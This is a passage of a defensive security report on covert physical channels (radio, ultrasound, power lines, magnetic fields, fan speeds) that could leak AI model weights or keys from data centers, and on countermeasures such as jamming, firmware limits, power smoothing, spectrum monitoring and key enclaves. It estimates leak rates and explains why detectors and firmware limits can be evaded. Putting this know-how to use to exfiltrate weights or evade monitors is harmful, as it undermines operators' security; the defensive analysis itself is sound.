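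Section 333 of the Communications Act prohibits willful interference with the radio communications of licensed or government stations. The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act* (2026) confirms that this prohibition does not bind the federal government. Contractors can share the exemption if a federal agency controls the equipment, takes responsibility for compliance and supervises the operators. The ruling covers defenses against drones, so a data center could not assume that it applies to covert channels.

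A companion ruling by the FCC (2026) requires a company that tests anti-drone jammers under an experimental authorization to control both the jammer and the equipment it jams, and not to cause harmful interference to any other authorized station. The ruling permits development and demonstrations but not regular operation.

Even prisons have struggled to get permission to jam phones. The FCC (2025) proposed letting them jam smuggled ones, which would be the first authorization of its kind for non-federal users. The plan was still pending in May 2026, and wireless carriers opposed it, according to a news report posted by Rep. David Kustoff (2026).

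The legality of a jammer wholly inside a shield is less clear. The 2026 ruling on federal use does not discuss shielded enclosures. An operator could reasonably argue that section 333 does not apply, because noise that stays inside the shield would not disturb licensed stations outside. But the 2012 advisory makes no exception for private property, and the ban on sales and imports could stop an operator from buying the equipment. MIRI thinks an enclosure may help with the legal problem but does not try to settle the question. An operator would need either a written answer from the FCC or a federal agency willing to take control of the jammer.

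UK law is similar. The Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it an offense to use equipment to interfere with radio communication on purpose, and a 2012 act allows authorized interference in prisons. In the EU, products must meet rules against harmful interference before companies can sell them, and jammers don't meet these rules because they are designed to interfere. The EU's radio equipment rules exempt equipment used exclusively for defense or state security. Who may operate a jammer depends on national law. A private operator should ask the national regulator, which in the UK is Ofcom, about using a shielded jammer.

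### Acoustic masking

Secure rooms use sound masking to keep listeners outside from making out conversations. Loudspeakers near doors and ducts, or vibrating devices attached to walls and pipes, produce noise at speech frequencies. Masking works poorly against a covert channel because the sender can choose frequencies that the noise doesn't cover.

A data hall's own noise has the same weakness. Much of it comes from fans, which produce tones at their rotation rate multiplied by their number of blades, and at multiples of that frequency. For a seven-bladed fan at 15,000 revolutions per minute, the lowest of these tones is at 1,750 Hz. Turbulent air adds broader noise, which generally weakens toward the ultrasonic range. The planted ultrasonic transmitter that reached 180 kb/s at 6 m used frequencies of 55 to 400 kHz, so an operator would have to measure the hall's noise up to at least 400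 kHz before relying on it for masking.

A loud hall does not close a narrowband channel even at audible frequencies. Suppose 85 dB of noise is spread evenly over 10 kHz. Each hertz then contains only 45 dB. A tone of 55 dB is 30 dB weaker than the hall as a whole, and people would be unlikely to notice it. A receiver tuned to a 1 Hz band, however, finds the tone 10 dB above the noise:

C = 1 × log₂(1 + 10) ≈ 3.5 b/s.

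A key would leak in 74 seconds, and a terabyte of weights in about 73,000 years.

Workplace noise limits leave little room for more audible noise. US rules allow an average of 90 dB over eight hours and require a hearing conservation program from 85 dB. EU and UK rules require hearing protection at 85 dB and set a limit of 87 dB at the ear. Raising the noise in a hall by 20 dB, from 85 to 105 dB, would reach a level that US rules allow for only one hour a day. These limits use a scale based on human hearing that gives ultrasound very little weight, so ultrasonic masking needs its own safety assessment.

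Ultrasonic noise is also hard to spread through a hall, because air absorbs a few decibels per meter at 100 kHz and far more at 400 kHz. Metal walls and bent air ducts are a better first defense. A masking device inside a pod can supplement them and switch off when a technician enters.

MIRI considers interrupted look-through particularly effective against sound, which takes about 9 milliseconds to travel 3 m, so the electronics can be much slower than for radio. In a bare metal enclosure, though, audible echoes of the masking noise may last for tenths of a second, long enough for a planted transmitter to detect the pause and stop. Ultrasonic echoes should fade sooner.

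### Noise on power lines and in magnetic fields

MIRI also proposes adding noise to each power cable, at the frequencies its filter lets through, and subtracting it at a monitoring sensor. It estimates that this could reduce each cable's covert capacity to tens of bits per second. To limit a cable to 30 b/s in a 10 kHz passband, the noise must be about 27 dB stronger than the hidden signal. At that rate, a pod's 64 cables could still carry 1.9 kb/s in total. The cluster's 4,096 cables could carry 123 kb/s, enough to leak a terabyte in two years if the attacker read every cable separately.

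Injecting noise is not a practical way to hide slow changes in load, because the noise would have to be as large as the 125 kW swing that malware can cause in one pod.

Magnetic noise takes less power. A 10% change in a Vera Rubin rack's load shifts the field 1 m away by about 1.7 microtesla, so noise 20 dB stronger is about 17 microtesla. A coil with 100 turns and a radius of 1 m produces that field at its center with about 0.3 amperes. The coils are difficult to place because magnetic fields weaken quickly with distance. A sensor next to a busbar may pick up much more signal than noise, and a sensor that measures the field's direction can partly separate the two. Several coils close to the racks, each producing independent noise, would work better than one large coil.

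### Dummy memory and processor work

Software can make the computers produce their own noise. Random memory reads and writes radiate at the same frequencies and from the same place as the signal from malware that transmits through memory access, so the attacker can't easily avoid the noise or separate it with several antennas. Guri suggests running such operations in the background but notes that they interfere with legitimate memory use, add significant overhead, and can be bypassed or stopped by malware with enough privileges.

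Using 1% of processing time for dummy work is equivalent to losing about 369 of the reference cluster's accelerators.

Ordinary workloads do not reliably provide the same protection. In *SATAn*, Guri leaked data through a disk cable while other programs were running. Dummy work also has a limited effect, because it runs on the same hardware as the malware, so its noise is unlikely to be much stronger than the signal. If the two are equally strong, the channel can still carry up to one bit per second per hertz of bandwidth, by the Shannon–Hartley law. Dummy work is therefore too weak to protect a server that holds keys, and it is also too wasteful to run on most accelerators.

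## Firmware limits on fans, clocks and power draw

Dummy work hides a signal in noise. An operator can also restrict what malware would vary to produce the signal, such as fan speed or processor workload. The operator can fix that speed or workload at one value, slow its changes, allow only a few coarse steps, or add random changes.

### How a limit on changes bounds the rate

Suppose software controls n devices separately, each device has M possible settings, and settings can change only at fixed moments T seconds apart. The settings can then carry at most

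R = (n / T) × log₂ M

bits per second. Unlike the Shannon–Hartley limit, this one does not depend on the noise or on the attacker's receiver.

A fan with four speeds that can change every ten minutes carries at most 2 bits per 600 seconds, or 0.0033 b/s. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes 21 hours to leak. But the GB300 reference cluster has about 74,000 tray fans. If malware could set each one separately and the attacker could tell them all apart, the limit would be about 250 b/s. A key would then leak in about a second, but a terabyte of weights would still take about 1,000 years. If all the fans in the hall had to run at the same speed, the limit would return to 0.0033 b/s.

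Fixed moments matter because the timing of a change can also carry data. If the rule only requires ten minutes between changes and software can then pick any second, the limit for the four-speed fan quadruples to about 0.014 b/s. To keep a key safe for a year, even a two-speed fan would have to hold each speed for 34 hours, so fixing the speed permanently is simpler near key servers.

### Fans and pumps

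*Fansmitter* (2016) shows how much the minimum interval matters. In that experiment, malware on a desktop computer sent data by changing a fan's speed, and a phone recorded the sound. Each bit took as long as the fan needed to change speed and then hold the new speed. Switching between 4,000 and 4,250 revolutions per minute with no holding time took about 4 seconds per bit. Forcing the fan to hold each speed for ten minutes would make such a channel about 150 times slower.

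Coarse fan-speed steps help less than slow ones because, although they reduce the number of settings, they make each change easier to hear. Fan noise rises with roughly the fifth power of speed, so a step from 4,000 to 4,250 rpm adds only 1.3 dB, while a step from half speed to full speed adds 15 dB.

If a fan responds to temperature, malware can change its speed by making the processor work harder, without touching the fan controls. The limit therefore has to apply to the fan's actual speed, not just its settings. An emergency override creates the same problem, so a fan that speeds up to prevent overheating should stay at the higher speed until a technician resets it.

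Running fans at a fixed speed uses more energy because a fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed. If each tray fan draws 15 watts at full speed and would normally average 60% of that speed, fixing all the fans at full speed would add about 1.7 kW per rack, or 0.9 MW for the cluster. It would also make the fans about 11 dB louder, which could push the hall past workplace noise limits. Fixing them at 80% speed would add 0.3 MW and 6 dB. Vera Rubin compute trays avoid the problem because they have no fans.

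Pumps need the same treatment, since changes in flow and pressure travel quickly through the coolant. If a pod's pumps draw 8 kW at full flow and would otherwise average 80% of that flow, running them constantly at full flow adds about 4 kW per pod, or 0.26 MW for the cluster. This closes the faster channel, but a busy rack still warms the water leaving it, and that slower temperature channel can be reduced only by limiting the racks' power draw.

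### Locked clocks

Processors normally change their clock frequency to save energy. Locking the clock stops malware from using the frequency as a signal, but malware can still signal by starting and stopping work.

In *COVID-bit*, Guri tested locked clocks against a working covert channel. The signal was 35 dB above the noise with the processor locked at 4.8 GHz, 28 dB at 3 GHz and 15 dB at 1 GHz. Locking the processor at 1 GHz therefore weakened the signal by 20 dB, but left the processor at about a fifth of its top clock speed. By the Shannon–Hartley law, the maximum data rate in a given bandwidth would fall by only 57%, because the original signal was so strong. Guri also points out that a locked clock prevents many components from saving energy. In a separate test, running random work on 48 threads was more effective, reducing a 37 dB signal to 1.5 dB, but it took up processor time.

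Guri produced the memory signal in *RAMBO* by starting and stopping memory traffic. This does not depend on a changing clock, and locking the memory clock would leave the traffic unchanged.

For accelerators, the locked frequency has to be low enough for every chip to sustain under full load. Otherwise some chips will hit their power limits and slow down, and their frequency will again vary with the workload. If this requires a 5% lower clock, work limited by computing speed loses the equivalent of about 1,800 of the cluster's accelerators. This is a large loss for a measure that leaves the main radio and power channels open.

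### Spread-spectrum clocks

Many computers vary their clock frequency slightly, a technique called spread-spectrum clocking. The clock typically sweeps over a range of about 0.5% some 30,000 times a second. This helps manufacturers meet radio emission limits, because regulators measure how much power falls within a narrow band.

At 800 MHz, a 0.5% sweep covers 4 MHz. A regulator's receiver with a bandwidth of 120 kHz measures only a small part of that range at any moment, so its reading can fall by up to 15 dB. The clock still radiates the same total power. A matched receiver, which follows the sweep, collects nearly all of it without taking in more noise, so the Shannon–Hartley limit barely changes. BitJabber's receiver also recovered energy from a spread clock.

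A simpler receiver can add up the power across the whole 4 MHz. This lets in about 33 times as much noise and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 15 dB, but a strong nearby signal would still be detectable. A secret, random sweep would be harder to follow than a regular one, though a receiver could still track a strong signal. Spread-spectrum clocking is worth leaving on because it costs almost nothing, but it should not count toward a guaranteed level of protection.

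### Power smoothing built to protect the grid

Recent AI racks already limit how quickly their power draw can change, to reduce the synchronized power swings that training causes. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) note in *EasyRider* that an NVIDIA H100 accelerator can drop its power by 80% almost instantly. Across a cluster, such swings can damage generators if their frequency matches a natural frequency of the generators or the power lines.

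Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, found that training swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. They compared three ways to reduce them:

- **Dummy work.** Their software, Firefly, runs matrix multiplications whenever an accelerator's activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it also tied up many processor cores, which had to check the accelerators' power every millisecond.
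- **Limits in the accelerator.** NVIDIA's GB200 can limit how fast its power rises and falls and keep it above a minimum, called the power floor. A stop delay holds the power at the floor for a set time after work ends. In a simulation with a floor at 90% of rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%. This feature wears out with use, so each chip has a counter that tracks its remaining life.
- **Energy storage in the rack.** Storage charges when the accelerators pause and discharges when they work, so it wastes much less energy.

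NVIDIA has since added capacitors that store 65 joules per accelerator and fill about half of each power supply, according to *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. A rack of 72 accelerators therefore stores about 4.7 kilojoules, enough to cover a 78 kW drop for 60 milliseconds. In a test that trained a language model, the capacitors cut peak draw from the grid by 30%.

Batteries can smooth much longer swings. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a 10 kW prototype that combines a battery with a filter of coils and capacitors. The prototype's draw from the supply never changed by more than 10% of its rated power per second. In a separate comparison on a small server, the design used 19% less energy than dummy work. The paper's model predicts a battery life of 10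 to 60 years, depending on the workload.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) assigns rack capacitors to power swings lasting from milliseconds to seconds, and site batteries to swings lasting minutes. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) proposes combining a battery and supercapacitors at the site's grid connection.

### What smoothing does to a deliberate signal

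A limit that prevents the large power swings a utility wants to avoid may not stop a covert channel, because an attacker needs only a detectable swing. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that allows a 100 MW training job to vary by 10 MW, which would be a very large signal for a covert channel.

A simple ramp limit does not affect small signals. If power may change by 10% of its rating per second, malware can still raise and lower it by 1% five times a second. Across the reference cluster, each 1% swing is about 780 kW.

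Jensen and colleagues' filter is better because it weakens large and small signals by the same number of decibels. By their formula, it works at least as well as a simple filter with a cutoff of 0.016 Hz. The table applies that formula to a 10% power swing across all 512 racks, which is about 7 MW. The last column shows the energy storage each rack would need to flatten the swing completely.

| Frequency | One cycle | Weakened by at least | Remaining swing | Storage to flatten it, per rack |
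|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 Hz | 17 minutes | 0 dB | 7 MW | 3,400 kJ |
| 0.01 Hz | 100 seconds | 1 dB | 5.9 MW | 340 kJ |
| 0.1 Hz | 10 seconds | 16 dB | 1.1 MW | 34 kJ |
| 1 Hz | 1 second | 36 dB | 110 kW | 3.4 kJ |
| 10 Hz | 0.1 seconds | 56 dB | 11 kW | 0.3 kJ |
| 100 Hz | 0.01 seconds | 76 dB | 1 kW | 0.03 kJ |

GB300 capacitors can flatten this swing at 1 Hz and above if their controller uses all the energy they store, but they cannot do so at 0.1 Hz. The battery filter works at lower frequencies, but each further 20 dB of attenuation requires ten times as much storage. With the prototype's cutoff, a 135 kW rack whose load can drop by 80% needs at least 0.3 kWh. Another 20 dB would raise that to 3 kWh per rack, or 1.5 MWh for the cluster.

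Even the battery filter does not protect a key. Suppose the unfiltered signal reaches the attacker's meter 40 dB above the noise at every frequency up to 10 Hz. The Shannon–Hartley limit is then 133 b/s without the filter and about 7 b/s with it, so a key leaks in less than 40 seconds instead of two. The weights are safe from this channel even without the filter, because a terabyte would take 1,900 years to leak.

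Smoothing protects weights better against leaks that use fast changes in load. Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) report in *Bit2Watt* that ordinary user programs can cycle an accelerator's power more than 6,000 times a second. Each cycle has two changes between high and low power, so one bit per change gives 12 kb/s. If the attacker could read all 512 racks separately at that rate, the terabyte would leak in 15 days. Flattening a 10% swing at 6,000 Hz takes less than a joule of storage per rack, so even small capacitors can greatly weaken the signal. Smoothing therefore complements the power-line filters at the shield, which usually let such frequencies through.

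Where the smoothing happens determines which receivers it stops. A site battery hides changes from a meter at the substation but not from one on the building's wiring. *EasyRider* (Jensen et al.) similarly notes that site batteries leave the internal power distribution exposed to swings. Storage in a rack protects the wiring outside the rack, but the busbar still carries the full change in current, so the signal remains in the magnetic field beside the busbar and in the heat in the coolant.

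A power floor in the accelerator weakens all of these signals at the source. On the GB200, however, power draw can still vary by at least 20% of rated power, so the largest possible signal is only about 12 dB weaker than with an 80% swing. None of these power limits does much to reduce radio signals from memory, which malware can produce with small changes in power.

An operator could use a large site battery more strictly by holding the grid draw constant for 15 minutes at a time and allowing only 16 levels. The site's power draw could then carry at most 0.0044 b/s, and sending a key at that rate would take 16 hours. Covering a 10% drop for 15 minutes takes a little under 2 MWh of storage, and an 80% drop takes about 16 MWh. The battery would also need enough spare capacity to avoid running out during an interval, since an unplanned change in grid draw would carry information too.

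The developers tested their smoothing systems with training loads and artificial load patterns. They measured power draw but did not test whether an attacker could still read a message. The attenuation figures above therefore come from a design formula and a prototype much smaller than an AI rack. An operator would need to test the finished system with a deliberate signal.

### When malware controls the firmware

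The main objection to firmware limits is that malware may remove them. *Fansmitter* warns that low-level malware can bypass fan regulation. Choukse and colleagues say that developers can program the GB200's smoothing settings from the server itself and that cloud providers can do so through a separate management connection. According to NVIDIA, users can access the GB300's settings through a command-line tool and a standard management protocol. An attacker with administrator rights might therefore relax the limits without changing any firmware.

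Signed firmware solves part of this problem because the device checks the maker's digital signature before it runs new code, which prevents malware from installing a modified version. But the genuine firmware may accept dangerous settings or contain a bug, and a malicious supplier can sign harmful firmware. The operator also needs a way to lock the settings so that no command from the server can change them.

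A hardware governor is harder to bypass. In the active filter built by Jensen and colleagues, one resistor and one capacitor set the maximum ramp rate, so changing it requires physical access to the circuit. Software only corrects the battery's charge, with currents of a few milliamps. However, Jensen and colleagues suggest that a future version might use digital control, which would make the filter easier to integrate with backup power but could expose the limit to malware. A buyer who wants the filter for security should ask for the analog version.

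Fans and pumps can have a separate controller with no data connection to the servers. Power supply fans often work this way already. One controller could run all the fans and pumps in a pod and change their speeds only at fixed times. Malware could still influence the controller's temperature sensors by heating the racks, but this would not raise the limit on the covert channel's data rate, which depends only on how often the controller can change the speeds. Technicians would have to walk to the pod to change a setting, but this equipment should rarely need adjustment.

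## Spectrum monitoring and searches for hidden devices

Malware that gets past a firmware limit still has to send a signal, which the operator can try to detect. Permanent sensors can monitor the hall for signals that don't belong there, while inspectors search the building for hidden transmitters and receivers.

### How a monitoring system works

Radio sensors record the spectrum around the racks. Software compares each recording with a baseline, a record of normal emissions for that place and workload, and raises an alarm if they differ. *Next-Generation Radio-Frequency Monitoring in Secure Environments* (Nguyen, Laird and Gross, 2023), an article in a US National Security Agency journal, sorts signals into normal, anomalous (unexpected in that place) and significant (a security threat worth investigating). The baseline has to come from clean machines, because if malware is already transmitting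 during the recording, the software will treat its signal as normal.

*Wideband RFI Monitor Requirements, Design, and Commissioning at DRAO* (2026) describes a monitor at a radio observatory that collects calibrated measurements without manual intervention and stores its detections in a database.

Covering the whole spectrum is much harder. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a scanning receiver can miss short bursts. One instrument they describe sweeps from 100 kHz to 20 GHz in about 20 milliseconds, so a one-millisecond burst has roughly a 5% chance of being on the air when the sweep reaches its frequency. Without sweeping, the same instrument covers at most 160 MHz at a time. Monitoring everything up to 50 GHz continuously, which is near the top of the copper links' range, would take more than 300 receivers of that bandwidth at each location. With one location per pod and four bytes per sample,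 the reference cluster would produce about 13 terabytes of recordings per second.

After an alarm, staff have to find the source. *SpyDir* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) used a portable antenna array to locate hidden cameras from the radio leakage of their internal clocks. The system worked at up to 3.6 m, with an average error of 6.3 degrees in direction and 20 cm in position. That is precise enough to pick out a single 60 cm wide rack, but the tests took place in ordinary rooms, without hundreds of other computers leaking similar signals.

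### Phones, planted transmitters and infected servers

Phones and ordinary radios are the easiest devices to detect because they follow published standards. Commercial wireless intrusion detection systems monitor for Wi-Fi devices, and some also cover cellular signals. A planted transmitter can avoid detection by sending short bursts, hopping between frequencies, spreading its signal across a wide band or imitating an approved device. Malware that transmits through unmodified hardware is even harder to detect because the component it uses emits signals in normal operation, and the malware changes only their pattern.

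IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set different goals for these targets in a program called SCISRS. Kolb (2020), in *Securing Compartmented Information with Smart Radio Systems (SCISRS)*, lists the following for its final phase:

| Target | Detection goal | False-positive goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary communication signals | 98% | 1% |
| Hidden or imitated signals | 50%, or 80% for kinds seen before | 10% |
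| Abnormal emanations, including some that software produces | 50% | 10% |

These are goals rather than results, and IARPA planned tests hard enough that about half the attempts would fail. The test rooms covered 1,000 to 5,000 square feet (93 to 465 m²) and imitated offices, not data halls. Virginia Tech (2024), part of one of the two teams that reached the final phase, reported that work on emanations was just beginning and gave no detection rates.

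A hidden receiver may transmit nothing. *To See or Not to See* (2025) reviews methods that make such a device detectable. EarFisher, for example, sends bait traffic and detects the memory activity in a radio that receives it. In an accelerator hall, the servers' own memory activity would probably mask this response, so keeping phones out remains the better defense against an insider's receiver.

### How weak a signal a sensor can detect

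The simplest detector measures the total energy in a frequency band. As it collects samples, the signal's contribution grows in proportion to their number n, but the random variation in the noise grows only with √n. *A Search for Halo Axions* (2018) derives the same relationship for a radio receiver in a physics experiment. The number of samples needed is therefore

n ≈ k² / (S/N)²,

where k depends on how reliable the detector has to be. A k of 6 gives about one false alarm per million tests and a 90% chance of catching the signal. If the signal is ten times weaker, the detector needs a hundred times as many samples.

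Take the earlier channel of 1 kb/s in a 1 GHz band, where the signal is 62 dB below the noise. If the defender's sensor receives it no better than the attacker does,

n ≈ 36 / 0.00000069² ≈ 75 trillion.

At a billion samples per second, detection takes about 21 hours. By then the attacker has about 9 megabytes, which is a negligible part of a terabyte of weights but enough for nearly 300,000 keys. A sensor with a 30 dB better signal-to-noise ratio would need 0.08 seconds.

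Those times assume that the defender knows the noise level exactly. In practice it changes with time and place, as *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) points out, and a slight rise in noise looks the same as a weak signal. Below a certain signal-to-noise ratio, called the SNR wall, no amount of listening helps. If the true noise power may be up to ρ times higher or lower than expected, *BCI-Walls* (2022), a paper on brain signals, gives the wall as

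S/N = ρ − 1/ρ.

An uncertainty of 1 dB makes ρ about 1.26 and the wall about 0.47, or 3.3 dB below the noise. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.1 dB lowers the wall to 13 dB below the noise. In the example, a sensor with a 30 dB advantage still receives the signal 32 dB below the noise, which is under both walls, so it would never detect the signal reliably. Reliable detection with 1 dB of uncertainty would require an advantage of about 58 dB.

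Detectors that look for structure can do better. GPS signals arrive 11 to 19 dB below the noise, by Kolb's figures, and receivers find them because they know the satellites' codes. A defender searching for a covert channel, however, does not know the attacker's code. *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (Bollig, Disch and colleagues, 2016) proves that a detector that tolerates an unknown noise level still has an SNR wall if the defender does not know exactly how the noise varies with frequency.

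### Why false alarms are likely

Attack researchers generally doubt that monitoring would catch their channels. In the disk-cable experiment, Guri expected a radio monitor to have many false alarms and a low detection rate, because every disk read or write produces emissions in the same band. The monitor would have to know the signal's shape in advance. Memory channels pose the same problem, since hundreds of ordinary program threads use memory constantly. *ODINI* gives a similar warning about monitoring magnetic fields.

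These are judgments about desktop computers, and neither Guri's disk-cable paper nor *ODINI* gives a measured false-alarm rate. Measured results on a related task look much better. *A Computational Harmonic Detection Algorithm to Detect EM Side Channel Leakage* (Bari, Chowdhury and Sen, 2024) tested three ways to detect emanations from a video cable. A fixed threshold was right 79% of the time, an image-recognition network about 95%, and an algorithm that searches for regularly spaced frequencies about 100%, at up to 22.5 m. But the algorithm only detects whether any electronics are leaking, and in a data hall some always are. The paper also reports a more relevant result, about 92% accuracy in telling from 16 m away which content was on the screen.

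Even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a large cluster. If software checks each of the 512 racks once an hour and 10% of the checks give a false alarm, guards get about 1,200 false alarms a day. To limit them to one a week, only one check in 86,000 can give a false alarm.

### The defender's advantages inside a hall

The defender can put a sensor much closer to the source than the attacker can. At 800 MHz, a simple antenna 1 m from a rack receives 40 dB more signal than the attacker's directional antenna 1 km away. A 60 dB shield between the two antennas raises the difference to 100 dB. If the rack's ordinary emissions reach 10 nanowatts in every 120 kHz slice of the band, roughly the US limit for a home computer, they raise the noise at the sensor by 40 dB. That leaves 60 dB, just above the 58 dB that the example required. With a stronger background or a phone inside the shield,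 the sensor would fall short.

MIRI proposes aiming a monitoring antenna at each pod. The antenna could work alongside the jammer if the jammer paused briefly to let it listen, a technique called look-through. MIRI would keep the sensors' sensitivity secret, as it would for its fiber monitors.

The operator also knows what the machines should be doing. Training repeats the same steps on a known schedule, so software can compare emissions at the same point in each step. It can also compare identical racks running the same job. If most racks become noisier together, the cause is probably the job, but if only one does, technicians should inspect it. Comparing racks could reduce uncertainty about the noise level and thus lower the SNR wall. This method fails if malware transmits from every rack at once, so the software should also compare the racks with recordings from clean machines.

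Two recent experiments support parts of this approach. In *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the emissions of one device and used it to monitor others of the same type. They built the system for a four-core Raspberry Pi, and it assumes a fixed clock frequency. In *What's Your NIC Whispering?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a probe beside a network card and tried to distinguish normal use from seven kinds of network attack. Their system scored 80.67% on macro-F1, a measure that counts both missed and false detections. The seven attacks do not include covert channels, but the test shows that an outside sensor can recognize what a busy component is doing. With one card per accelerator, the reference cluster would need 36,864 probes, while Wang and colleagues intend the method for a small number of sensitive devices.

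Monitoring receivers can also create risks. *Can Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Protect Passive Radio Sciences?* (2026) warns that they emit radio noise unless engineers shield them carefully. They are also the best-placed receivers in the building, so an attacker who controlled them would not need to plant others. Raw recordings should therefore stay on an isolated network.

### Power lines, sound and processor activity

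Power meters can easily detect large, slow signals, and software can check whether the job schedule explains a swing in a rack's power draw. Detecting faster signals requires a sensor on each cable, and the sensor must cover the frequencies that the cable's filter lets through. Ordinary power converters also produce noise at those frequencies, so each sensor needs its own baseline.

Microphones must cover ultrasound up to at least 400 kHz. A steady ultrasonic tone that starts during a training run and matches no fan or power converter is reason to search for a hidden device. MIRI recommends listening for hidden signals in sound and on power lines, but gives no measured detection rates for either.

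Software can also look for the activity that creates a signal. Guri plotted disk use by the attacking program beside that of a web browser, and the two were visibly different. He still considered detection very difficult in practice, because legitimate programs can behave similarly and malware can run inside a trusted one. *ODINI* predicts many false alarms from monitoring processor load and notes that malware can evade the monitoring software. Detection is easier on an AI cluster than on an office computer because the cluster runs only a few approved programs, so any unknown process is suspicious. However, this check would miss malware hidden in the training software.

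### Steps in a TSCM sweep

Technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM) are searches for hidden microphones, transmitters and other listening devices. In a data center, a sweep could have four steps:

1. The team records the radio spectrum inside and outside the hall and traces every signal it cannot explain. It should arrive unannounced, since an attacker can switch off a remote-controlled device.
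2. It searches walls, ceilings and furniture for electronics that are switched off. A nonlinear junction detector sends out a radio signal and listens for multiples of its frequency, which semiconductors send back. The detector is useless on a server, which is full of semiconductors.
3. It looks for unexpected warm spots, fresh holes and unfamiliar parts. Thermal cameras work best on walls and doors, because a one-watt device is practically invisible beside a 135 kW rack. Chen and colleagues also note that some hidden cameras give off very little heat. To expose drilling from below, MIRI suggests putting a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which shatters if a drill hits it.
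4. It checks the wiring against the drawings. A reflectometer sends a pulse down a cable and measures the echoes, which can reveal a splice or an extra branch. Power cables have to be off for this test.

The table estimates the effort for a two-person team. All the times per item are assumptions.

| Task | Quantity | Time per item | Team hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio survey | 64 pods, plus 8 hours outside | 1 hour | 72 |
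| Search for switched-off electronics | 7,300 m² of hall surfaces | 1 minute | 122 |
| Thermal and visual inspection | 1,026 racks | 15 minutes | 257 |
| Power cable checks | 4,096 cables | 2 minutes | 137 |
| Optical cable checks | 2,210 cables, a 1% sample | 2 minutes | 74 |

The total is about 660 hours, or 83 working days, not including opening the servers. Checking all 9,216 compute trays would take more than 18,000 hours at the two hours per tray assumed for delivery inspections.

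### Periodic sweeps or permanent sensors

Sweeping the whole cluster every three months would take about 5,300 person-hours a year, the work of three full-time employees. A transmitter planted at a random time would operate for an average of 45 days before the next sweep. At 1 Mb/s, it could send about half a terabyte in that time.

Permanent sensors can react within seconds if the signal is strong enough to detect. They would take about 3,500 staff hours a year, or two full-time employees, assuming one sensor per rack, four hours of upkeep per sensor, and one false alarm a day that occupies two guards for two hours. The sensors also need protection against tampering. MIRI suggests embedding their electronics in clear resin with reflective particles, which form a unique pattern that inspectors can check. But radio sensors miss recorders that don't transmit and transmitters that haven't started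 yet, and only a physical search is likely to find those.

### What 40 years of sweeps found

The US Joint Security Commission reviewed government security practices in 1994. Its chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* cites a classified study showing that initial and routine sweeps inside the United States had uncovered few bugs in the previous 40 years. Its examples are hazards such as a live telephone connection or a two-way intercom into a secure area. Sweeps found little in places with good physical security and access controls, and the overwhelming majority of technical attacks on US interests took place overseas. The Commission recommended ending routine domestic sweeps and searching only in response to a specific threat.

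This is good evidence that routine sweeps of well-guarded US offices rarely found devices, but weaker evidence that few devices were there. The chapter gives neither the number of sweeps nor their success rate. If the teams caught one device in ten, there were ten times as many as they found. Sweeps may also have deterred attackers. The study covered planted surveillance devices, so it provides no evidence about malware that turns a server into a transmitter.

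Evidence published since then is limited. In 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security placed sensors around Washington and observed activity that looked like cell-site simulators, fake phone towers that trick phones into connecting. Nguyen and colleagues report that some of it was near the White House. This shows that permanent sensors can detect suspicious transmitters, but the finding concerned phones across a city, not bugs in secure rooms. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that spies had hidden tiny chips in servers. Guri cites this as fact, but the companies involved denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a chip.

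US agencies have since funded continuous monitoring. SCISRS is one example, and PNNL's *Radio Frequency Signal* describes another, a permanent system that the US national laboratory is developing to protect government facilities. The Commission's finding is a reason for an AI operator not to sweep every pod each quarter. The operator would make far better use of the same specialists by having them sweep the hall thoroughly before it receives any secrets, and search again after construction work, a break-in or an unexplained alarm.

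## Protecting key stores or weight servers instead of whole halls

Slow covert channels mainly threaten small secrets. If an operator encrypts the model weights everywhere outside the accelerator chips, the most valuable small secrets are the keys, and a few racks can hold all the long-lived ones. The operator can then focus most of its effort on an enclave (a small, separately protected part of the facility) instead of protecting all 1,026 racks to the highest standard.

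### The case for concentration

A side channel (a physical trace of a computer's work, such as its power draw or radio emissions) can leak the key that decrypts a model's weights. In its report on securing model weights, the US research institute RAND (2024) cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from electrical emanations outside a room. RAND also notes that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel.

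A key enclave could work in five steps, based largely on the encrypted data path that Thiergart and colleagues describe in their draft SL5 Standard:

1. Storage servers hold the weights only in encrypted form. The master key stays in the enclave, in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them.
2. An accelerator proves its identity and firmware version by signing a message with a key built into the chip. Engineers call this attestation.
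3. The enclave encrypts a working key so that only this accelerator can open it, and sends it over optical fiber.
4. The accelerator decrypts the weights inside its own package, and encrypts whatever it sends to other chips or back to storage.
5. It erases the working key when the job ends.

Malware on the surrounding server can then read only encrypted weights. It can still transmit data by radio or power draw, but it doesn't have the key.

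Older US military guidance likewise advises shielding as small a volume as possible. The Corps of Engineers prefers one large shield to several small ones, but it assumes that all the equipment needs shielding, and encryption reduces the amount that does.

A small enclave also makes some very strong protections practical. Assume it has four racks of ordinary servers drawing 7 kW each. These are within the power limit of ETS-Lindgren's 80 dB shielded cabinet. By the earlier link budget, a phone 10 m from such a cabinet could receive a 256-bit key in 26 minutes. If the cabinets stand inside a bolted 60 dB room, the total is 140 dB and the key takes about 50 years, as long as both layers keep their ratings. (The cabinet blocks less above 5 GHz.)

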